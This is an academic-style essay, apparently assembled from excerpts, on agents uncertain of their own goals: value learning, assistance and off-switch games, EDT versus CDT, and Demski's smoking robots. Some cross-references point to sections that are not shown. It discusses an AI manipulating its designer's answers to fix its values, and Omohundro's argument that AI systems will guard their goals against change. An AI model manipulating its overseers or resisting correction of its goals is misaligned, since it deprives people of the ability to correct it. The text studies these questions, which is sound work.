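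Suppose Joan can give to a charity, and she thinks she is equally likely to be generous or selfish. Giving would be a net loss of 1 unit of utility if she is generous and 5 if she is selfish. She would also like to believe that she is generous, and being certain of it would add 4 units. If giving would prove her generous and refusing would prove her selfish, she would gain those 4 units by giving. That outweighs a loss of 1 but not a loss of 5, so Joan gives if she is generous and refuses if she is selfish. Either way, she learns which she is.

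Now suppose that confidence in her generosity is worth 12 to her. If she would give even when selfish, giving is no evidence of generosity and leaves her 50% confident, which is worth 6. Refusing would still convince her that she was selfish, which is worth 0. The difference of 6 outweighs the cost of 5, so she gives whether or not she is selfish, and caring more about what she is like prevents her from finding out.

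Joan knows how good it would feel to be generous and how a generous person and a selfish person would each behave. She doesn't know which she is, although her choice depends on it. It may seem odd that a cost of 5 could stop her from giving when she doesn't know the cost is 5.

Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole avoid the oddity by appealing to memory. In their models, a person has some knowledge of her motives when she acts but may later forget them. She remembers her actions more reliably, so she later infers her motives from what she did. Knowing this, she may turn down a drink today so that tomorrow she can think of herself as someone with willpower. Her ignorance comes after the choice, and an agent with a perfect memory would not have it.

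### Machines with an uncertain objective

AI researchers have proposed to build agents that are uncertain about their objectives on purpose, because designers find it hard to write down everything they care about. Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, proposed giving an agent a pool of possible utility functions. As the forum entry *Value learning* explains, the agent also gets a probability distribution over the pool, and the probability of each function depends on the agent's interactions with its environment. If $h$ is a complete history of what the agent does and observes, then the agent chooses the act $a$ that maximises

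$$\sum_h P(h \mid a) \sum_U P(U \mid h)\,U(h).$$

The inner sum scores a history by the utility functions that would be probable *given that history*. In an example from the post *Value learners and wireheading*, a drone that delivers sandwiches has to evaluate each action by the utility function it will have after the action, not by the one that looks best now.

Dewey's agent knows which utility functions are in the pool and has a rule for what counts as evidence for each, but it doesn't know which functions the evidence will favour. If the pool doesn't include the right function, the agent will never find it.

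In an *assistance game*, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and colleagues introduced in 2016 under the name cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a person and a robot have the same payoffs, but only the person knows what they are. Imagine that Ann wants either tea or coffee. The robot's payoff is however well Ann does by her own preferences, and it has to learn those preferences from what she says and does. So the robot knows that its payoff depends on Ann, and it knows how likely she is to act in various ways if she wants tea. It doesn't know whether she wants tea. (The game does assume that Ann knows her own preferences, which is the usual assumption about types again.)

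Their later *off-switch game* shows why one might want a robot like this. Suppose the robot has a plan that is equally likely to be worth 10 or −6 to Ann. If it carries out the plan without asking, the expected value is 2. If it switches itself off, the value is 0. If it waits and lets Ann decide, she will allow the plan when it is worth 10 and switch the robot off when it is worth −6, so waiting is worth $0.5 \times 10 = 5$. If the robot were certain that the plan was worth 10, it would gain nothing by waiting.

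### What finding out is worth

Waiting for Ann is one way to get information about a utility function, and the same calculation gives the value of self-knowledge. Suppose an agent must choose between two acts, A and B, and gives equal probability to two candidates for its own utility function. The first assigns 10 to A and 0 to B, and the second assigns 0 to A and 8 to B.

If the agent acts without finding out more, A has an expected utility of 5 and B has 4, so it should choose A and expect 5. If it finds out which candidate is correct before it acts, it can choose A in one case and B in the other, and expect

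$$0.5 \times 10 + 0.5 \times 8 = 9.$$

So it should pay up to 4 to find out.

The agent may only have access to an unreliable test. If the test is right 80% of the time, A has an expected value of $0.8 \times 10 = 8$ when the test favours the candidate on which A is better, and B has an expected value of $0.8 \times 8 = 6.4$ when it favours the other candidate. The two results are equally likely, so the agent's expected value with the test is 7.2.

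| Accuracy of the test | Expected utility with the test | Most the agent should pay |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 9 | 4 |
| 80% | 7.2 | 2.2 |
| 60% | 5.4 | 0.4 |
| 55% | 5 | 0 |

The test that is right 55% of the time is worthless, because the agent would choose A whatever the result. Even when the test favours the other candidate, A is still worth 4.5 and B only 4.4.

An ideally rational agent will therefore learn its utility function only if good enough evidence is available at a low enough price. If the perfect test costs 5, the agent should decline it and remain ignorant. If only the 80% test is available, the agent should buy it but will still be fairly unsure.

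The value of a test also depends on what the agent already believes. If it is 90% confident that A is better, it expects 9 without a test and 9.8 with a perfect one, so a test is worth at most 0.8. If it is certain that A is better, it has no reason to test, even if it is mistaken about its goal. This is a problem for the claim that rationality always gives an agent a reason to find out its goal.

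The agent also doesn't need to learn its whole utility function. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* points out that an agent with only one choice to make, between two actions, needs just two numbers from each candidate utility function, one for the value of each action. The agent has no reason to spend resources learning how it would rank outcomes that none of its actions could bring about.

#### Finding out by trying

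If the agent faces the same choice many times, it can learn from experience. Suppose it will choose between A and B ten times, and it tries A first. If it gets 10, it keeps choosing A for a total of 100. If it gets 0, it switches to B, which gives 8 each time, for a total of 72. The average is 86, compared with 50 if it chooses A every time.

Cyert and DeGroot (1987), in *Some Examples of Adaptive Utility*, describe exploration as an investment that yields information. The more an agent explores early on, the sooner it can determine its utility function. Houlding (2008), in *Sequential Decision Making with Adaptive Utility*, presents their theory as a generalisation of Bayesian decision theory to agents whose preferences are initially uncertain, so under this theory that uncertainty is not a failure of rationality.

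But experience helps an agent learn its utility function only if the agent can tell how much utility it has received, which Halpern and colleagues treat as an optional assumption. A person can often tell whether she liked the fish she ate, but a machine would need a way to measure how well things had gone by its own standards. An agent that could do this would already have a good deal of access to its utility function.

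#### Thinking before acting

An agent might also learn what it values by thinking. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, describe an arborist and a baker who both want a rare orange. Each sees only two options, dividing it or fighting over it. When they think about what "divide the orange" could involve, they realise the arborist mainly wants the seeds and the baker mainly wants the rind, so both can have what they want.

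London and Mohseni call this *value refinement*, and they prove that it has positive expected value if it is free and the agent thinks that more specific versions of its best option might differ in value. They also assume that the agent doesn't expect refinement to raise or lower the value of an option on average. For example, suppose dividing the orange seems to be worth 6 to the baker. She expects one way of dividing it to turn out to be worth 8 and another 4, but doesn't know which is which. If she agrees to divide it without thinking further, she gets 6 on average. If she thinks first, she can insist on the way worth 8.

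This doesn't guarantee that every rational agent will find out what it values, for two reasons. First, London and Mohseni show that when each round of thinking has a fixed disutility and brings less benefit than the round before, the agent should stop once the disutility of the next round would exceed its expected benefit. A rational agent will therefore leave some of its values unexamined. Second, their agents are bounded. They contrast them with an ideal agent that has already evaluated every possible refinement and so has nothing left to gain from thinking. That agent's values are fully settled by stipulation, but whether it has any beliefs about them is a further question.

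Refinement can also make self-knowledge unnecessary. London and Mohseni consider an agent that doesn't know how to weigh two values against each other, and show that if it examines its options more closely, it may find one that is better by both values. If the hospital robot found a route that was quicker and quieter than the others, it could take that route without learning how much weight it gives to noise.

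#### When the agent can influence the answer

Giving something up to get information makes sense if the way the agent asks doesn't affect what is true. In *Motivated Value Selection*, Armstrong (2015) discusses agents that learn their values and so may have an incentive to manipulate the learning.

Suppose our agent can ask its designer an honest question, or a leading question to which the designer always replies that A is better. If the agent treats any reply as settling what its utility function is, it will prefer the leading question, which guarantees an outcome it will score at 10, while the honest question is worth only 9. If the agent instead treats the reply as *evidence* about its utility function, the leading question is useless and leaves the agent at 5, because the designer would have given the same reply whatever the agent's utility function was.

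An agent that treats replies as evidence about its goal is trying to find out what that goal is. One that instead chooses a goal that is easy to satisfy is not doing this, though it could end up knowing its chosen goal perfectly well.

#### Comparing the candidates' scales

The figure of 4 depends on an assumption about how the candidate utility functions are scaled. Doubling all of a utility function's numbers leaves the preferences it represents the same, so we could just as well have said that B is worth 16 according to the candidate that favours it. If the agent acts without learning which candidate is correct, it should then choose B, for an expected utility of 8. If it learns this first, it can expect 13, so it should be willing to give up as much as 5 units of utility for the information.

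Boutilier's main point is that decisions based on expected expected utility depend in this way on how each utility function is written down. For the hospital robot, we assumed that a minute costs one point under both candidates. We could instead have assumed that a given amount of noise costs the same under both, and that the cost of a minute differs. The half-weight candidate's costs would then double to 18 and 21. Going through the ward would have an expected cost of 16.4 and going around it 17, so the robot should go through the ward after all.

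The preferences that the candidate utility functions represent don't determine which scale to use. The designers could specify one, or the agent's preferences while it is still uncertain could help determine it. But an agent that chose A while uncertain might do so because it thinks the candidate that favours A is likely, or because it puts that candidate's utilities on a larger scale, as Sadowski's point about tastes and beliefs suggests.

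### Does the uncertain agent know its goal after all?

One can object that an agent of this kind fully knows its goal, since it knows the candidate utility functions and their probabilities, and its goal is to maximise the probability-weighted average of those functions.

The objection has some force while the agent has no way to learn more. An agent certain that A is worth 5 and B is worth 4 would also choose A. But that agent would give up nothing for a test of which utility function is correct, whereas the uncertain agent would give up as much as 4 units of utility. To explain this difference, the objector has to say that an act's value depends on which candidate function is correct, and that the agent knows how. Whether the agent is ignorant of its own goal therefore depends on what makes a candidate correct and whether that fact already guides the agent's choices.

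For Dewey's agent, the objection seems right. The designers' rule fixes how probable each utility function is given any complete history, so it also fixes a single score for that history. The agent can compute this score for any history one describes to it, and is uncertain only about which history will happen. (Having the rule in its program doesn't yet give it any beliefs about the rule, as Shannon's chess program illustrates.)

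In an assistance game, which candidate utility function is correct depends on what someone else wants. Suppose Ann wants tea. The robot acts on the goal of giving Ann whatever she wants, and it may know that this is its goal. Bringing tea is not a further goal that the robot has without knowing it, because Ann's wish for tea has no effect on the robot until it has some evidence of that wish. If she had wanted coffee and behaved in the same way so far, the robot would have done exactly the same things. Still, the robot knows its goal only under a description, since it can't say whether bringing tea would count as success.

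Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, describes agents that start in a similar position. The designers of such an agent can't refer directly to things in its model of the world, because it hasn't learned the model yet. The designers might instead specify a person by name, address and photographs, and the agent has to find a match in its model. If the agent finds no match, it fails or keeps looking.

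Maria's case is different because she is uncertain about what she will want tomorrow. Today she wants a restaurant where she will enjoy her meal, and she can know that this goal is guiding her now without knowing whether she will want fish.

The baker's case is less clear. London and Mohseni describe refinement as specifying more precisely the commitments an agent already endorses. If the baker wanted the rind all along and only now notices, she was ignorant of something about her own goals. But if her preference for the rind formed as she thought about it, there was nothing for her to know beforehand.

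The objection fails for Joan, at least in Bodner and Prelec's model. Take the version in which confidence in her generosity is worth 4 to her. If she maximised the average of her two candidate utility functions, she would put the loss from giving at 3 and would give. But if she is in fact selfish, she refuses because her loss would be 5, even though she thinks a loss of only 1 is just as likely. Her choice depends on her actual utility function, not on the average she could work out from her beliefs.

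## Acting on a utility function the agent has no beliefs about

Joan's choice depends on a utility function that she doesn't know she has. Some decision theorists have assumed that this can't happen to a rational agent, because they needed the assumption to defend a rule of choice.

The rule is evidential decision theory (EDT), under which you should choose the act whose performance would be the best news. Under its main rival, causal decision theory (CDT), you should choose the act with the best expected effects. The same act is usually best under both, since acts with good effects are normally good news. The best acts can differ when an act is a sign of something it doesn't cause.

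### The tickle defence

Suppose that smoking doesn't cause cancer. A gene causes cancer instead, and the same gene tends to give people a craving for cigarettes. In a group of 200 people, the figures might look like this:

| | Smokers | Smokers with the gene | Non-smokers | Non-smokers with the gene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 people with the craving | 90 | 72 | 10 | 8 |
| 100 people without it | 10 | 1 | 90 | 9 |

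73% of smokers have the gene, but only 17% of non-smokers do. If that is all you know, smoking would be strong evidence that you have the gene, so according to EDT you shouldn't smoke unless you care very little about cancer. According to CDT, you should smoke if you would enjoy it, because abstaining wouldn't remove the gene.

But you presumably know whether you have the craving. If you have it, your chance of having the gene is 80% whether you smoke (72 out of 90) or not (8 out of 10). Smoking then gives you no further evidence about the gene, so EDT agrees with CDT. This argument is called the *tickle defence* of EDT, where the "tickle" is the craving.

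Some problems of this kind don't involve a craving, but the philosopher Ellery Eells argued that a rational agent always has a substitute for one, which Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, calls a metatickle. Eells assumed that a hidden cause can affect a rational person's choice only by giving her beliefs and desires that make the act look best. If she knows what those beliefs and desires are, the act gives her no further evidence about the hidden cause. Richard Jeffrey, who developed EDT, made a similar argument about an agent's beliefs and desires at the end of deliberation.

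*Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory* (Armendt 1988) sets out what the defence requires. The agent's choices must depend only on its beliefs, desires and deliberation, and the agent must know this. It must also be aware enough of those beliefs and desires. If it sometimes fails to do what it chose, it must not think that these failures are connected with the hidden cause.

### Self-knowledge as a premise

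The tickle defence relies on the premise that a rational agent has self-knowledge to show that EDT and CDT agree, but it gives no reason to accept that premise. Armendt grants that an agent can know a great deal about itself and should use what it knows, but he objects to the assumption that a rational agent *must* have all this knowledge.

David Lewis had already made a related reply in *Causal decision theory* (1981). He accepted that the defence works for a fully rational agent, if full rationality includes self-knowledge, but he thought decision theory should also advise people who are only partly rational. Such a person may face a real conflict between EDT and CDT because "he cannot quite tell the strengths of his beliefs and desires before he acts". Eells himself wanted a decision theory to apply to less sophisticated agents. Lewis was willing to count self-knowledge as part of full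 rationality, but this makes the connection between the two a matter of definition.

The defence does not establish that rationality requires self-knowledge. Someone who is sure that EDT is the right rule, and that a rational person with the craving would smoke, might conclude that rational people must know their desires, since otherwise EDT would give the wrong advice. But it would be at least as reasonable to conclude that EDT is the wrong rule. CDT recommends smoking to anyone who would enjoy it, whether or not they know about their craving.

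Self-knowledge doesn't always bring EDT into line with CDT. Sobel (1986), in *Metatickles and Ratificationism*, imagines a man in a cinema who wants popcorn but is nearly sure that the vendor has sold out. He also believes that a subliminal message flashes on the screen if and only if there is popcorn, and that he will go for some only if the message influences him. Going would therefore be evidence that there is popcorn, so EDT tells him to go. As he notices that he is inclined to go, he becomes more confident that there is some. Sobel grants that the man might deliberate until his act gives him no further evidence either way. But by then deliberating has convinced him that there is popcorn, so EDT still tells him to go, while Sobel thinks he should stay in his seat.

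Armendt discusses an example from Bas van Fraassen that raises a different difficulty. Two prisoners deliberate alike and are prone to the same slips, such as confessing after deciding to keep quiet. These slips don't come from their beliefs and desires, so a prisoner who knows all his own beliefs and desires still learns something about the other prisoner from what he himself does.

### Deliberating until there is nothing left to learn

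Eells and Jeffrey said little about how an agent's self-knowledge develops while it deliberates. Brian Skyrms worked this out for Newcomb's problem and found that the defence can fail. Huttegger tries to repair it.

In Newcomb's problem you can take an opaque box, or take both that box and a transparent one containing \$1,000. A good predictor has put \$1,000,000 in the opaque box if he predicted that you would take it alone, and has otherwise left it empty. CDT recommends taking both boxes, since that gets you an extra \$1,000 whatever the predictor did. But if the million is 90% likely given that you take one box and 10% likely given that you take both, EDT values one box at \$900,000 and both at \$101,000. In general, let $d$ be the difference between those two probabilities, here 0.8. Then

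$$V(\text{one box}) - V(\text{both}) = 1{,}000{,}000\,d - 1{,}000,$$

so one box looks better to EDT whenever $d$ is more than 0.001. If the agent's knowledge of its own attitudes brings $d$ down to zero, EDT recommends both boxes.

In Skyrms's model, an agent becomes more confident that it will choose whichever act currently looks better, and $d$ approaches zero only as the agent becomes certain what it will do. An agent that starts out undecided leans towards taking one box, and $d$ falls as it grows more confident that it will. When $d$ reaches 0.001, the two acts look equally good, so the agent stops there, nearly certain that it will take one box. If it became any more certain, $d$ would fall further and taking both boxes would look better, so it would become less certain again.

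In Huttegger's model, $d$ keeps falling as long as the agent's act is evidence about the million, even if the agent is still undecided. He argues that an agent shouldn't stop examining its attitudes just because two acts look equally good, when there may be more to learn. The agent may lean towards one box at first, but $d$ eventually drops below 0.001 and the agent becomes certain that it will take both.

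This is a better account of how an agent could use self-knowledge, but Huttegger still assumes that the agent has introspective access to its beliefs and desires. He also stipulates that examining them removes the correlation, which is why $d$ falls. He says that this need not always happen, since you might believe that the predictor knows more about how you make decisions than you could learn by deliberating. Huttegger sees nothing irrational in that on the face of it. He says only that you would not regard yourself as acting with *integrity*, which requires that your choice come purely from your beliefs, your utilities and a decision rule that you accept.

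It seems possible to be rational without this kind of confidence in oneself. Armendt imagines someone who believes that space aliens influence a random 1% of his choices in ways he can't detect beforehand. He is perfectly rational in the other 99%, but he can't be sure that any given choice comes only from his own beliefs and desires.

#### Having the inputs without beliefs about them

Huttegger quotes one argument that might show that rational action requires self-knowledge. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker said that it isn't clear how someone could act on their beliefs without introspective access to them, though he allowed that this access could be unconscious. If acting on beliefs does require such access, and the same is true of desires, then any agent that acts on a utility function has some access to it.

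Huttegger claims less than this. He says that full rationality need not require self-knowledge, but that a decision theory can't guide an agent without access to the inputs for calculating expected utility. "Access" could mean that the agent has beliefs about its utility function, or only that the numbers reach the part of the agent that calculates expected utility, as they do in Shannon's chess program. But the chess program has no beliefs about itself, so one might suspect that an agent with a detailed model of the world and its own place in it would have to include its goal in that model.

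### Robots that don't know whether they like smoking

Abram Demski describes an agent that doesn't know its own goals in *Smoking Lesion Steelman*. He complains that the usual smoking example is badly posed. It assumes that people with the gene smoke more, but if everyone followed evidential decision theory and knew the set-up, they would all have a reason not to smoke. He therefore constructs a case in which the correlation between the gene and smoking has to come from the agents' own calculations.

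His robots have two parts. A belief module contains the robot's probabilities and, if it follows CDT, its beliefs about causes. This module has no information about the robot's utility function. A decision module uses the probabilities and the utility function to calculate the value of each act, then chooses one. The belief module has no access to the robot's source code or the decision module's workings, so there is no tickle. Its only evidence about the utility function is what the robot does.

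A factory has made equal numbers of two types of robot. Smoke-lovers gain 10 from smoking. The others lose 1, because of the expense. Every robot loses 100 if a hunter destroys it. The hunter has a list of the smoke-lovers' serial numbers and destroys only the robots on it, all of them, whether or not they smoke. The robots know all this but can't see the list, and none of them knows which type it is.

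| | The hunter destroys it | The hunter spares it |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke-lover smokes | −90 | 10 |
| Smoke-lover abstains | −100 | 0 |
| Other robot smokes | −101 | −1 |
| Other robot abstains | −100 | 0 |

#### If the robots follow CDT

Smoking doesn't attract the hunter, so the belief module puts the chance of destruction at 50% whether or not the robot smokes. A smoke-lover's decision module therefore values smoking at $0.5 \times (-90) + 0.5 \times 10 = -40$ and abstaining at $0.5 \times (-100) = -50$, so the robot smokes. A robot of the other type abstains, because its decision module values smoking at −51 and abstaining at −50.

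Each robot does exactly what it would have done if it had known its own type, but when it chooses, its belief module assigns only a 50% probability to its actual type. The robot is goal-opaque, yet it still maximises the expectation of its utility function.

#### If the robots follow EDT

An EDT robot also has to consider what its act would indicate. If all smoke-lovers smoked and the others abstained, smoking would be a nearly certain sign that the hunter was coming. A smoke-lover would then value smoking at about −90 and abstaining at about 0, so it would abstain. But if smoke-lovers smoked no more often than the others, smoking wouldn't be evidence of anything. A smoke-lover would again compare −40 with −50, and would smoke.

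To find the point where these pressures balance, Demski assumes that every robot occasionally smokes at random, at some very small exploration rate. The other robots smoke only at that rate. Let smoke-lovers smoke $k$ times as often. A robot that smokes is then a smoke-lover with probability $k/(k+1)$. Nearly all robots of both types abstain, so a robot that abstains is a smoke-lover with a probability of about 50%. A smoke-lover is indifferent when

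$$10 - 100 \cdot \frac{k}{k+1} = -50,$$

which gives $k = 1.5$. At that point a robot that smokes has a 60% chance of being a smoke-lover, so smoking is worth $0.6 \times (-90) + 0.4 \times 10 = -50$, the same as abstaining. Demski suggests that a little noise in the robots' calculations could keep them at this balance.

One of the post's commenters worked out the result for other proportions and checked it with a simulation. If a fraction $n$ of the robots are smoke-lovers, and $n$ is below 0.9, then

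$$k = 1 + \frac{1}{9n - 10n^2}.$$

When the fraction $n$ of robots that are smoke-lovers is above 0.9, the hunter is so likely to come anyway that smoke-lovers smoke a fraction $10 - 9/n$ of the time. This is about 53% when $n = 0.95$.

With equal numbers, almost every EDT smoke-lover abstains and the hunter still destroys it, so it ends up with −100 when it could have had −90 by smoking. Demski thinks EDT is mistaken here. Lewis accused EDT of recommending that people manage the news, like the proverbial ostrich. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, agree but think that Newcomb's problem, which Lewis relied on, doesn't prove it. Demski's robots seem a clearer example, since the EDT smoke-lovers give up a real benefit to avoid a sign of something they can't affect.

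The two rules also affect what the robots can learn about themselves. A CDT robot that knows how the others choose can conclude that it is almost certainly a smoke-lover if it has just smoked, and that it almost certainly isn't if it has just abstained. For an EDT robot, smoking raises the probability that it is a smoke-lover only to 60%, and abstaining leaves it at about 50%. Unlike Joan, who kept herself ignorant because she wanted to think well of herself, the EDT robots have no preferences about what they believe. They remain ignorant because they want to avoid the hunter.

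### Payoffs that favour EDT

Another commenter replied that ignorance of this kind can be just as bad for CDT. In his version the robots don't mind destruction. Smoking makes a smoke-lover happy, which is worth 10, and then terribly ill, which is worth −100. So smoking is worth 10 to a smoke-lover that the hunter destroys before the illness starts, and −90 to one he spares. The other robots get −100 from smoking whether or not he destroys them, and abstaining is worth 0 to every robot.

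A CDT smoke-lover values smoking at $0.5 \times 10 + 0.5 \times (-90) = -40$, so it abstains. But because it is a smoke-lover, the hunter is certain to come, and smoking would have given it 10. An EDT smoke-lover reasons that only smoke-lovers ever have a reason to smoke, so if it smokes, it must be a smoke-lover, and smoking is worth about 10. It smokes and gets 10.

The commenter doesn't discuss exploration here, which complicates his result. If smoke-lovers have so far smoked only at random, smoking is no evidence of type, and the EDT smoke-lover also calculates −40 for smoking. It has a reason to smoke only if smoke-lovers already smoke more than nine times as often as the others. So the smoke-lovers in a population of EDT robots could settle into either smoking or not smoking, and the population would do better than one of CDT robots only if they settled into smoking.

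A third commenter defended CDT by retelling the case. A kingdom contains good and evil people who don't know which they are. A magic sword guides good people to heroic deeds but makes evil people extremely itchy for life. If most people are evil, it seems sensible to leave the sword alone, even if you are good. Real people might feel a warm glow when they imagine wielding the sword, and could take this as a sign that they were good. But the case assumes that the belief module has no "tickles", meaning inner signs of this kind.

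I think the sword story makes CDT's advice look reasonable given what the agent believes, but believing so little still puts the agent at a disadvantage. A robot that knew it was a smoke-lover would smoke in both versions, whichever decision rule it followed.

### Averaging over the two types

The commenter who reversed the payoffs also thinks the robots' calculations are wrong because they combine the probability of being one type of robot with the utility function of the other. On Demski's payoffs, a smoke-lover multiplies 10, the value of smoking and surviving, by the probability that the hunter spares it. But the hunter spares only robots that don't love smoking, so no robot ever gets that 10.

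He proposes to match them up:

$$E[U \mid a] = P(S_1 \mid a)\,E[U_1 \mid S_1, a] + P(S_2 \mid a)\,E[U_2 \mid S_2, a].$$

Here $S_1$ is the hypothesis that the robot is a smoke-lover, $S_2$ is the hypothesis that it isn't, and $U_1$ and $U_2$ are the two utility functions. On Demski's payoffs, smoking is now worth $0.5 \times (-90) + 0.5 \times (-1) = -45.5$ and abstaining is worth −50. Every robot gets this result, so they all smoke. Smoking is therefore no evidence of which type a robot is, and EDT and CDT agree.

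This is the same averaging over candidate utility functions that the hospital robot used. Here it means that the decision module no longer gives the robot's own utility function a special role. Robots that dislike smoking smoke anyway, and if someone secretly swapped the utility functions of two robots, neither would act differently. Each robot's effective goal is now the average. The robots' beliefs include both utility functions and how common each type is, which is enough to work out that average. The repair therefore produces a different agent, one that its own utility function no longer guides, so it doesn't show that a hidden goal can't guide a rational agent.

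We can compare the methods by how well the robots do on average, judging each robot by its own utility function and ignoring the rare random choices. For EDT with the reversed payoffs, the table assumes that smoke-lovers have got into the habit of smoking.

| How the robots choose | Demski's payoffs | Reversed payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| CDT | −45 | 0 |
| EDT | −50 | 5 |
| Averaging | −45.5 | 0 |
| CDT or EDT, with knowledge of their own type | −45 | 5 |

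Demski looked for a rule that would do well on both sets of payoffs without self-knowledge. He suggested that a robot should suppose it performs an act, update its beliefs about its type, and then calculate how much better that act is than the alternative with those beliefs held fixed. On his own payoffs, a smoke-lover scores smoking at 10 and abstaining at −10, so it smokes. But the commenter calculated that with the reversed payoffs, abstaining scores 90 minus 100 times the probability that an abstaining robot is a smoke-lover. If smoke-lovers smoke at least as often as the others, that is at least 40, compared with 10 for smoking, so the robot abstains. Demski accepted the correction.

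Self-knowledge is sometimes useful to these robots, but how much they should give up for it depends on the payoffs. A CDT smoke-lover with Demski's payoffs should give up nothing, because smoking is better by 10 whichever type it is. With the reversed payoffs, it should give up as much as 5 to learn its type, because it could then smoke if it learned that it was a smoke-lover and abstain otherwise.

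### A badly designed agent or an irrational one?

Demski concedes that his robots are "simply a bad agent design". He adds that the design isn't an unrealistic extrapolation of current AI systems, or an especially bad model of how people can be ignorant of their own values. He would have preferred an example with a better-designed agent but didn't have one.

A commenter tried to give an example in which CDT and EDT differ. An agent can go on a mission worth 100 if it succeeds and −1,000 if it fails. It thinks success is 50% likely, but it can first do a calculation that lowers its payoff by 10 and moves the probability to either 1% or 99%. CDT says to do the calculation, which is worth 34.5 overall. The commenter thought that an EDT agent couldn't settle on always calculating, because going on the mission would then be a sign that the calculation had given 99%, and going without calculating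 would look even better. The commenter therefore expected the agent to calculate usually but not always. The reply was that an EDT agent takes into account everything it knows, including that it hasn't done the calculation. The commenter agreed that the example failed, but said it at least gave an idea of how badly designed an agent has to be before CDT and EDT differ.

Even if Demski's design is bad, it doesn't follow that his robots are less than ideally rational, because a design can be bad without violating any norm of rationality. Someone with no sense of smell is worse at noticing gas leaks, but we don't call them irrational for it. To exclude the robots as counterexamples to the claim that ideally rational agents know their goals, we need to find a norm of rationality that they break.

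The CDT smoke-lover can have coherent probabilities and update them correctly on everything its belief module observes. It also picks the act with the highest expected utility according to its actual utility function, so it meets Buchak's more demanding reading of expected-utility choice, unlike the paperclip machine with the sign error.

A utility function in the decision-theoretic sense scores outcomes, and these can include outcomes in which the agent has a different utility function. Someone who cares about honesty can think it would be bad if she became a happy liar, although the happy liar wouldn't mind. Similarly, a smoke-loving robot can assign 10 to smoking and surviving, even in the case where it turns out not to be a smoke-lover. It then uses one utility function and one probability function throughout, as the axioms require, so the charge of mixing types doesn't show that it is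 incoherent. The charge would be a good objection if the 10 measured how much the robot would enjoy smoking, because a robot of the other type wouldn't enjoy it.

A more promising norm is that an agent should use all the information it has. Huttegger attributes a requirement like this to James Joyce, who holds that a fully rational decision comes from a maximally informed state of mind. It seems careless for the belief module to give the utility function a probability of only 50% when the function is stored inside the robot, but information can be stored inside an agent, even in its source code, without being part of the agent's evidence. Requiring that an ideally rational agent's evidence always include its own utility function would exclude the robots, but it would also assume the conclusion, because an agent that responds correctly to such evidence knows its goal.

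One could also object that the robot is two agents working together, a belief module with no goal and a decision module with no beliefs, so neither acts on a goal of its own that it knows nothing about. But by that reasoning, no program that keeps its model of the world separate from its scoring of outcomes would be a single agent, even if it also stored a perfectly accurate description of its own goal. The two modules of a smoke-lover also produce one set of coherent preferences, which is normally enough for decision theorists to treat something as one agent.

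So Demski's CDT robot refutes the entailment if the norms are coherence and expected-utility choice. The robot knows that it has one of two utility functions and knows exactly what both are, but the entailment requires it to know which one it is pursuing. Its ignorance may not last, because a CDT robot that remembers what it did will know which function it has after smoking one cigarette. The example therefore doesn't refute the weaker claim that rational agents *tend* to know their goals, at least for agents that know what the possible utility functions are and often face choices on which those functions differ.

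The robots may also have trouble if they can design their own replacements. One commenter suggested that EDT robots could avoid their problem by turning themselves into CDT robots that consult their hidden utility function directly. Another replied that a robot that dislikes smoking would be reluctant to do this because, for all it knows, the hidden function might make its successor smoke. It would rather write "smoking is worth −1" into the successor explicitly. Its decision module would score that design higher than the alternative, so the robot could identify its own utility function without first knowing that it was its own. But an EDT smoke-lover that wrote "smoking is worth 10" would give itself evidence that the hunter was coming, so it would have the same reason not to write this as it had not to smoke.

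## Whether preserving one's goals through self-modification requires knowing them

An agent that can rewrite its own program seems to have a better reason to learn its goal than one that can't, because a bad rewrite could permanently change that goal. Omohundro (2008) argues in *The Basic AI Drives* that advanced AI systems will try to clarify their goals and represent them as utility functions. He calls this a drive, meaning a tendency that such systems will have unless something explicitly counteracts it.

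### Omohundro's argument

Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, presents the argument in roughly these steps.

1. A capable system can change its own software and hardware. If a change helps it learn faster, it benefits for as long as it runs. If a change subtly alters its goals, the damage lasts just as long.
2. So the system will want to understand itself in detail before it changes anything.
3. Future versions of the system will want to change themselves too, and the system wants those changes to serve its present goals.
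4. Its programmers may have left those goals buried in an algorithm. If the goals are only implicit in a complex program, later changes probably won't preserve them.
5. So the system will be motivated to work out what its goals are and make them explicit.

Omohundro's example is an agent that loves books. If its goal isn't clearly defined, a mutation or a suggestion from an arsonist might give it the goal of burning them.

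On this argument, the system has a motive to find out its goals, but finding out may not be worth the effort, and the system may get the answer wrong. Suppose the hospital robot wants to write down its goal for a successor. It looks through its recent trips, which all happened to involve routine samples, and writes that each minute carries a penalty of 1 point. But the penalty is 2 points a minute when the sample is urgent. The successor will therefore take urgent samples around the ward, for a total penalty of 21, when going through the ward would have incurred only 18. The robot would have done better to leave its goal implicit in the planner.

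The argument also starts with an agent that protects its goals before it knows what they are. When the agent predicts the results of a harmful change to its code, its implicit goals lead it to judge those results as bad, so it rejects the change. If implicit goals can guide its choices about its own code, it isn't obvious why the agent has to make them explicit. Omohundro's reason is that implicit goals are unlikely to survive, so the argument depends on that claim.

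### Would a system without explicit goals bother?

In the forum thread *Why would an AI try to figure out its goals?*, the original poster doubts that every intelligent system would have this motive. Programmers might cobble together a system from "shallow insights", with no explicit goal-directed design, whose decisions happen to look to us as though they serve certain goals. Such a system would have no particular reason to stabilise those goals. It may be anthropomorphic to expect a program to figure out what it really wants, as people talk of doing. Another participant thought Omohundro's claim was true only as "P implies P" is true, because Omohundro postulates a system with the right properties and then concludes that the system has them.

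One commenter replied by defining an agent as, roughly, something whose actions steer future events towards its goals. An agent's own future design is one of the things it can most easily control. If it built a successor with different goals, future events would move towards those goals instead, which contradicts the assumption that it was an agent with the original goals. So the agent has to specify its successor's goals, and to do that it needs to figure out its own.

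This reply helps only if the cobbled-together system is an agent in the commenter's sense, which the original poster doubted. Even for agents, the last step doesn't follow. A third commenter pointed out that you can construct a composite number without specifying its factors. If you count out 7,387 pebbles, you have counted out 83 × 89 of them, whether or not you know it. Similarly, an agent might build a successor with the right goals without saying what they are. The first commenter agreed that the goals needn't be explicit, as long as the successor's goals are close enough to the original's.

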